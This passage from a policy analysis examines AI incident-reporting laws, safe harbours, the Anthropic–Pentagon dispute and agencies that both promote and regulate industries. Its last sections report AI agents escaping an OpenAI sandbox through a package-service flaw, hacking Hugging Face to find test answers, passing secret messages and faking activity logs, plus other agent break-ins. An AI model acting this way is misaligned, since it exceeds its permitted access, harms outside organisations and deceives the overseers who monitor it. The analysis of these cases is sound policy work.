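The $20 million in expected lost contracts in the table is modest for this industry. It equals a 10% chance of losing a $200 million contract, the size of the one Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Within a year, the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's models. The dispute was over contract terms rather than a safety report, but it is a public example of one government acting as both a developer's customer and a source of sanctions.

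Anthropic's terms prohibited two military uses of its Claude models: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, drawing on the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

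Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in the first on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She voided one of the designations, along with a ban on contractors and a directive to the whole government to stop using Claude. Agencies could still choose another supplier through the ordinary process.

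Mint Research (2026), a newsletter that summarised the orders in detail, describes the evidence that persuaded Lin, who saw it as a sign that the stated risk was a pretext. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. The department's regulations assign that kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, one day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract language, writing "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had also threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

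On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a company that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly does not pose a supply-chain risk under the statute. Lin's ruling for Anthropic, under a different statute, remained in force.

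Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the related concern that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply-chain risk.

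Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or shut down a model already running on the department's systems, and the government did not rebut this. A safety official wants a developer to be able to correct or withdraw a faulty model, but a military customer may see that ability as a threat. A developer that expects both to read its report has good reason to be vague about how much control it keeps.

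The dispute doesn't prove that developers will stop reporting. Anthropic reported the episode with the visa forms to the government months after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. But Anthropic had less Pentagon business left to lose than its competitors, which had seen what happened to it.

### Does protection let companies off?

Under a safe harbour, the public accepts a smaller penalty in exchange for information, and not everyone thinks this is a good trade. The argument became more pressing in November 2026, when the White House acted on liability.

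Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues against special legal treatment for AI companies in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Her argument extends beyond incident reports to the industry's requests for its own regulator, immunity from antitrust law and an end to state rules. She argues that companies that warn of catastrophe are the last ones that should escape ordinary law. Liability discourages companies from building dangerous products because investors avoid products that could attract enormous lawsuits. Lawsuits have also forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed, and disclosures from product liability cases encouraged rules on seat belts and labels. Teachout would give private citizens and whistleblowers more power to sue, partly because a company may capture a single federal regulator but would struggle to capture every court and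 state attorney general.

Kaplow and Shavell provide a reply, but it covers only limited protection. If a company that reports still pays what it would have expected to lose by staying silent, the discount doesn't reduce its incentive to be careful. The safe harbour in the table is slightly too generous to meet this condition. A $5 million discount would have been just enough to make the company report. With the $10 million discount, an incident costs it $25 million instead of the expected $30 million, so it has a little less reason to be careful. Full immunity would weaken that incentive far more, and Teachout is right to oppose it.

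The reply also works better for fines than for damages. A government that reduces a fine gives up its own money in return for information it wants. If it cancels the claims of people a model has harmed, they lose compensation so that the government can get the information. The FAA's waiver avoids this problem because it covers only the FAA's own sanction.

Even without a safe harbour, people disagree about whether reporting increases a company's legal exposure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that it could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, which wants a national database of AI incidents, expects the opposite, because a company that reported problems and fixed them has evidence that it acted reasonably. They may have different companies in mind, since reports help a developer that acted on them but hurt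 one that reported the same fault three times and released the model anyway. There seems to be little reason for the law to shield the second developer.

Khan notes that OpenAI's own proposal keeps liability for severe harms and offers no blanket safe harbour, although the proposal states this as a single principle and leaves Congress to work out the standard.

Teachout's remedies and a narrow safe harbour are more compatible than they look. Lawsuits supply much of F, the loss a developer faces if found out, and whistleblowers raise p, the chance of being found out. Suppose Congress protected developers so thoroughly that the company in the table stood to lose only $10 million if found out. Silence would then cost it $3 million on average, less than the $15 million cost of reporting to a recipient with no contracts to withhold, so it would no longer file even that report.

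## What happens when one agency both promotes and polices an industry?

An agency has a dual mandate when the law tells it both to promote an industry and to regulate it. The usual worry is that its officials have reasons to play down the reports they receive, so even a candid report achieves little. Governments have often split such agencies after a disaster, on the theory that promotion had weakened oversight. The theory is plausible, but it is surprisingly hard to show that splitting an agency makes an industry safer.

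### How promotion can crowd out oversight

Drawing on economics, Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that when two of an agency's goals conflict and only one is easy to measure, the agency will put too much effort into that one. This happens because Congress cannot watch everything an agency does, so it bases its rewards, such as bigger budgets and wider powers, on results it can measure.

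Promotion is fairly easy to measure, because officials can count new reactors, flights or data centres. Safety is harder to measure, because success means an accident didn't happen. Suppose a lenient agency lets the chance of a major accident rise from 1% a year to 2%. The chance of getting through five years without one falls only from about 95% (0.99^5) to about 90% (0.98^5). The lenient agency will probably have a clean safety record and better growth figures.

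Biber stresses that this distortion occurs even when officials share Congress's goals and the industry has not "captured" the agency into serving the companies it regulates. Appointing more honest officials would therefore not solve the problem. The US Forest Service, for example, had to produce timber and also protect wild land. There was evidence that as timber became more valuable, the service increasingly reopened areas it had closed to logging. Congress responded in 1964 by reserving decisions about wilderness areas for itself, but it has no time to make thousands of technical judgements about reactors or AI models.

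Agencies could try to measure safety better, but Biber thinks their history and staff often get in the way. An agency attracts people who believe in its main mission. Officials who have spent years helping an industry grow may see a safety problem as an obstacle to their work, and their careers may depend on the industry's success.

Incident reports should help with safety oversight because they let an agency count near misses before anyone is hurt. But an agency that also promotes the industry may not welcome these reports. A hundred near misses may show that companies are reporting honestly, but they are also bad publicity for a product the agency is trying to promote abroad.

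### What a single agency can do better

Economists expect an agency to perform tasks better together when the tasks make each other easier. Engineers who assess what an AI model can do could advise on both military purchases and safeguards. A company could also report its computing clusters once instead of twice.

After the 2008 financial crisis, supporters of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, argued that supervising banks gave it valuable data for setting monetary policy. Carrigan recounts this argument in *Structured to Fail?*, a study of regulators with competing missions. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) similarly concludes from a formal model that one agency can do better than two when the work behind the competing goals needs coordination, even though unclear priorities harm performance.

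Someone also has to settle conflicts between goals. Biber thinks it would be "just plain silly" to put separate agencies in charge of logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. Another agency would have to coordinate them, and it would face all the conflicting goals. Lee (2019) adds that holding an agency to one core mission encourages selective attention. For instance, an AI safety agency with no other duties might give little thought to how a delay would affect hospitals waiting for a useful model.

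The case for a single agency is stronger for collecting information than for acting on it, because promoting the industry and policing it conflict when the agency must decide whether to delay a release.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue the nuclear weapons programme, encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards. Officials were in a hurry because they feared Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes a commissioner who worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

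The two civilian jobs soon conflicted. In January 1956, a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that engineers had little experience with, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

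The AEC's own staff were more optimistic than the panel, and in August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

The AEC also tried to keep the panel's report to itself. After Congress's oversight committee heard about the report from a worried commissioner, the AEC offered the committee a copy only on condition that it stay confidential. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

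The committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Congress chose more modest reforms in 1957. It gave the expert panel a permanent basis in law, required public hearings on every reactor, and ordered the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licence applications, which at least made it harder for the AEC to overrule the panel in secret. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill provided government accident insurance that the industry badly wanted.

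In the early 1960s the AEC put its regulators under a separate director and moved them to a different site, but it still had to consider the industry's commercial interests. When critics complained in the late 1960s that nuclear plants were releasing water warm enough to harm fish, the AEC replied that it had authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But the AEC also opposed bills to extend its authority unless coal and oil plants faced the same rules, because it feared nuclear power would become less competitive. When tests raised doubts about emergency cooling systems, the AEC acted hastily to avoid licensing delays and a loss of public confidence. Walker and Wellock do credit its regulatory staff with imposing many safety requirements over the industry's protests.

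By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the safety regulator that emerged from the split. Critics said that the Atomic Energy Commission was like a fox guarding a henhouse, while President Nixon wanted an agency that could license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. Congress passed the law splitting the commission in October 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A second new agency took over research and development and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

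The split gave safety officials the final word on safety, so officials responsible for promotion could no longer easily overrule them. It did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A stuck valve let cooling water escape, the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC.

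The more useful lesson for a reporting regime is that similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. After the accident, the NRC created an office to review operating data from every plant and decided to station at least two inspectors at each site. Those reforms addressed the known causes of the accident more directly than splitting the agency had.

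### A change of wording at the Federal Aviation Administration

A 1958 law required the FAA both to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* describes the criticism of this arrangement after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. That October, Congress used the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* to change the wording of the mandate, but the FAA kept both roles.

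The new wording replaced "promote" with "encourage". Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, pointed to a note with the bill in which lawmakers said they did not intend to change how the FAA did business. The U.S. Code (2011) lists safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce, but the list still includes "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". Thirteen years after the change, Biber still used the FAA as an example of an agency with conflicting goals.

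The effects of the new wording are hard to establish. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer in the United States over the next two decades, but better aircraft, training and data could explain that. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators criticised the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing, whose own employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Removing the word "encourage" as well would not have changed that arrangement. The FAA had made a more practical reform in 1976, when it asked NASA to collect confidential reports of mistakes.

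### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, sold leases for offshore drilling, regulated the rigs and collected the government's share of oil and gas revenue. The department combined these jobs in 1982 because dividing them had worked badly. The US Geological Survey, an agency of scientists, had neglected revenue collection, losing the government several hundred million dollars a year. The Survey also shared responsibility for offshore leases with the Bureau of Land Management, which led to disputes and backlogs.

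In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, spilling several million barrels of oil. About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because its missions conflicted. A new office took over revenue collection that October. A year later, the department divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

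There was good evidence that some MMS staff were too close to the industry. Investigators found that employees at a Louisiana office had accepted meals, sports tickets, and hunting and fishing trips from offshore companies. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and some had known people in the industry all their lives. The split would not have ended those friendships, because they didn't depend on the agency's mandate.

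In *Structured to Fail?*, the dissertation behind the later book, Carrigan (2012) found little support for the standard explanation that the MMS was lax because it did not want to restrict the drilling that brought in revenue. The agency's revenue collectors and offshore regulators barely worked together. In 2008, 74% of its business specialists were in Colorado, where it ran revenue collection, and 69% of its engineers and investigators were in Louisiana. Congress let the agency keep some lease income for its budget but fixed the amount in advance, so approving more drilling would not have brought the agency more money.

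The leasing staff and the safety regulators worked closely together, and Carrigan accepts that their goals could conflict. He still attributes the agency's priorities mainly to politics. From the mid-1990s, presidents and Congress pushed for more offshore production, and polls showed growing public support for it. A 2006 law was meant to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been off limits. Shortly before the spill, President Obama said that oil rigs "today generally don't cause spills". A separate safety regulator would have faced the same political pressure.

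Carrigan's argument is convincing on revenue but less so on leasing. A separate regulator could not have ignored Congress, but it could have made its objections clear. Some MMS scientists thought the agency was paying too little attention to environmental risks, and they worked for an organisation that also sold leases. Carrigan accepts that separation could make a difference if it protects safety officials from political pressure.

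The split also brought back some of the problems the MMS was set up to solve. The Interior Department wrote in its plan that the new leasing and safety bureaus would need "close program coordination". No spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon has happened in US waters since, but none had happened before 2010 either, so the lack of one doesn't show whether the split made drilling safer.

### Do agencies with mixed duties perform worse?

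Famous disasters are a poor sample because agencies that combine two jobs successfully don't prompt hearings. Carrigan therefore compared 144 federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to programmes across almost the entire federal government between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took the part of each score that measured whether a programme achieved its goals, on a scale of 0 to 100, and calculated a weighted average for each agency.

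The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9, compared with 56.9 for the other 106. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for each agency's budget and political leaning, and about the same in comparisons of agencies within the same department. A review of the 2017 book, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that agencies with mixed duties scored 32% lower than those that only regulated and 17% lower than those that did not regulate at all.

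These figures support the general suspicion of agencies with mixed duties, but not the specific claim that they sacrifice regulation to promotion. Within the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. If promotion had been crowding out oversight, the regulatory programmes should have scored noticeably lower. Carrigan also used a staff survey to test whether confusion about goals explained why mixed agencies scored lower than others. It explained some of the difference, but mixed agencies still scored lower when their staff understood the goals equally well.

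The scores came from the Bush administration grading its own programmes, and agencies with more conservative leanings got higher marks. A difference in leaning as large as the one between the Labor and Interior departments went with a gap in scores of about 11 points, larger than the gap Carrigan was studying, though he adjusted for leaning. An agency could also score well by setting itself easy goals. The "other work" in the study included research and grants of all kinds, so many of the mixed agencies were not promoting the industries they regulated.

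*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. Staff who must both support and restrain the same company are less sure how their work fits the agency's goals. Such conflicts are a particular concern for frontier AI because a few developers would receive much of the support and most of the scrutiny.

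The study warns that separating conflicting missions within an organisation can cause coordination failures, while ranking them can lead staff to neglect some. It does not conclude that governments should always separate the jobs. Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, likewise argues that combining competing missions is sometimes the better choice, even though agencies that combine them tend to perform worse. An agency may receive two jobs because they are hard to separate, and it might have done worse with only one of them.

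### The Commerce Department and CAISI

The US Commerce Department both promotes and restricts AI, mostly through different branches. Its International Trade Administration helps American companies sell abroad. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. BIS runs the export controls and the industrial base surveys, but it must also promote American leadership in strategic technology.

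The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in a more delicate position. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its mission. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation.

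CAISI still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its mission also includes assessing foreign AI, serving as the industry's main contact for government testing, and resisting foreign rules the department considers burdensome to American companies. It depends on developers, who give it access voluntarily, and on a department that wants to export their products.

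CAISI still found faults in American products under its new mission. In 2025 it discovered security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The two parts of CAISI's mandate were easy to reconcile in this case because the company wanted a secure product and the repair was quick.

CAISI's public evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 also served both of the department's purposes. CAISI found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than leading American ones, and Lutnick presented the result as proof of American dominance. The technical findings may well be right, but they also help promote the export programme.

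A harder case would arise if CAISI found a serious flaw in a leading American model just before a major export deal. There is no public evidence that the department has suppressed such a finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because CAISI can share its results privately with developers, and outsiders would rarely know what it had not published.

### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, aims to develop the country's AI industry and build public trust in the technology. It gives the Ministry of Science and ICT much of the responsibility for both. The ministry supports research, training data and data centres, and the government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

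The same ministry receives the safety reports. Developers of the largest systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The implementing decree sets the compute threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer.

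Under Biber's theory, this kind of arrangement is risky. The ministry can easily count data centres and investment, but it will have little evidence of good oversight from a few confidential safety reports. However, its staff can use what they learn from supporting the industry to ask better questions about safety.

It is too early to tell which effect is stronger. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a lack of penalties in 2026 is not evidence that the ministry has been lenient with companies. The grace period shows that the government was willing to delay enforcement to help the industry adjust, but a government with a separate regulator might have done the same. No known study examines the Act's effect on safety.

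### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, but after the Fukushima meltdown in 2011, the government moved nuclear regulation to the environment ministry, as Carrigan recounts.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mostly avoids the conflict between promoting and policing AI by including very little regulation. Its stated aim is to encourage research, development and use of AI. A headquarters led by the prime minister and made up of all the cabinet ministers sets the overall plan. The Act does not require developers to file regular reports on training runs or safety tests. Instead, the government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, ask companies for information and offer them advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for those that refuse.

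Japan's government tried this approach in January 2026, when the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month. But several other governments, some of which could impose large fines, were pressing X at the same time, so it is hard to tell from this case whether the Japanese law works by itself. The government also has to know about a problem before it can make a request, as it did with the Grok images, which were public.

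### China's registration of AI services

China divides promotion and oversight among several agencies, though they write some rules together. Seven of them issued the main regulation on generative AI in 2023, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, and the industry and science ministries. The regulation's stated aims are to promote the technology's healthy development and to protect national security and the public interest.

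Before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's security and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing includes the training data, the safeguards and the company's test results. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to reject. The administration publishes a list of registered services, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. Safety officials can use this list to find the company responsible for a service, and industrial officials can use it to see how fast the market is growing.

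Chinese chatbots routinely refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and a company that ignored such limits would risk losing its permission to operate. This shows that officials can make developers change their models even while the government is promoting the industry, at least when the government cares a lot about the result and can test for it by asking the model a list of questions.

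There is much less evidence that registration has reduced other dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or models that evade human control. The filing requirement applies to services offered to the public, so it can miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally. A refusal rate is a poor measure of those dangers, because a model could refuse every question about forbidden politics and still be skilled at breaking into computers.

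## How do the state and EU reporting laws work, and what have they caught?

Unlike China's filing requirement, the reporting laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union at least partly cover models that a company uses only internally. Lawmakers wrote them mainly for safety officials. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outside organisations' computers, but none of the break-ins clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident. The EU's definition also has gaps, but its regulator can demand answers without waiting for an incident report, and so far that power has mattered more than the definition.

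Lawmakers had little experience to draw on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

### What California collects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires four kinds of document:

- a safety framework, which large developers publish and review at least once a year;
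- a transparency report, which every frontier developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model;
- a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which large developers send to the state in confidence, normally every three months;
- a report on each critical safety incident, which every frontier developer sends to the state in confidence.

In the framework, a company explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. The company must also cover its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it. It must legally follow the framework it publishes, though the state doesn't tell it what to promise. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification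 within 30 days.

Outsiders can then compare what a company does with what it promised. About six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, according to Fortune (2026). The framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3 Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and there is no known ruling on it.

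Requiring companies to follow their frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study of the law, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

The internal-use summaries could be very valuable, because developers usually use their strongest models internally first. But SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that does no assessments has no summary to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that tying a reporting duty to assessments encourages companies to skip them or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. SB 53 sets no such requirements, although a company must carry out any of these assessments it promises in its framework. A company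 can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one it chooses.

Both kinds of confidential report go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs companies to a secure portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but the clause allowing this doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits on sharing confusing, because assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

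The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. That would cover about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Josh You's estimate. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. Both kinds of company probably worry much more about bad publicity or a victim's lawsuit.

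### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES is short and gives the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

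An event qualifies only if it fits one of these descriptions:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

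"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

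The invented events below show where this leaves the line.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control and injures one person | Yes | Loss of control caused bodily injury |
| A foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No | Theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| A model steals $900 million from banks by itself | No, unless a further category applies | The loss is under $1 billion and nobody gets hurt |
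| A model fakes its activity logs during ordinary work | Perhaps | The answer depends on whether this shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk |

Late amendments to the bill added the injury condition to the categories for weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a guide to the final text. The Act's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, in which property damage from a theft of weights is enough.

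### New York and Illinois shorten the clock

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They define a critical safety incident as California does but give developers 72 hours to report one.

New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It aligned several definitions with California's and gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Cal OES has a much narrower rule-making power, which lets it accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Fees from developers will fund the New York office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* puts the maximum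 penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The state senate's account also describes a different trigger, which may matter more than the shorter deadline. New York developers must report when they "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred, whereas California's deadline runs from when they discover one. Suppose a company has good reason by 10 March to think that a model deceived its monitors in a reportable way, but doesn't confirm it until 20 April. Its report would be due by 13 March in New York, but in California the company could argue that it had until 5 May.

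Apart from the 72-hour deadline, Illinois's law seems to differ less from California's. Arnold and Llerena mention Illinois when they complain that useful findings about internal models could end up "locked away" in a state agency.

A New York report will contain the same four items as a California report, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Officials will therefore get the same brief notice sooner, which helps in an emergency, but they won't learn much from it about the cause.

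### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Their only route out was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

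Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena compared the event with each part of the state definition. The event injured nobody and did little financial damage, so three of the four categories didn't apply. The models had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack by themselves, two behaviours California associates with catastrophe, but the damage was too small for the event to count under those headings.

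The remaining category was deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The exclusion for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's report treats the exclusion as covering the whole evaluation, but the statute applies it only to the deception category.

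The hardest condition to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk". Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage its mistakes could do, and the Hugging Face attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an investigation in which they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence made deception much easier to establish. Snow's answer now looks weaker, though OpenAI could still argue that the episode didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Cal OES is not known to have revised its judgement.

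Snow had to answer before anyone had published the most relevant facts. Arnold and Llerena had identified this problem in July, noting that the definition requires a developer to settle difficult questions about deception and risk before it files a report, even though reporting is meant to bring out the facts that would settle them.

Even the August investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. The company limited it to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. OpenAI may have mentioned the irregular activity in a confidential internal-use summary, but outsiders cannot check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

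California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. The governor ordered new safety rules in September, and the state published its next steps on mandatory standards in November.

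### Medicare and Gemini

Two other incidents involved long delays. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes one in which an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

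Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines might not have prevented the Medicare delay, because they apply only to critical safety incidents and there is no public sign that the breach injured anyone. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to Cal OES. SB 53 contains no general duty to notify the victim or a foreign government, so California would have had to decide whether to ask the US government to tell the Australian government.

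The Gemini case raises a different problem, because the outside laboratory may have been the first to see what the model had done. Under SB 53, only frontier developers must report incidents, and their 15-day deadline starts when they discover one. A testing firm can report through the public channel but doesn't have to. The law also wouldn't have informed the public any sooner, because Cal OES keeps incident reports confidential and its annual summaries, which start in January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

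Journalists also uncovered a hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied it to OpenAI's agents, and the company hadn't disclosed it. SB 53 didn't cover it either.

California law requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, KQED notes. Depending on what the agents took, Hugging Face may have had a clearer legal duty to disclose the attack than the company whose models carried it out.

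### What the EU's AI Office can do

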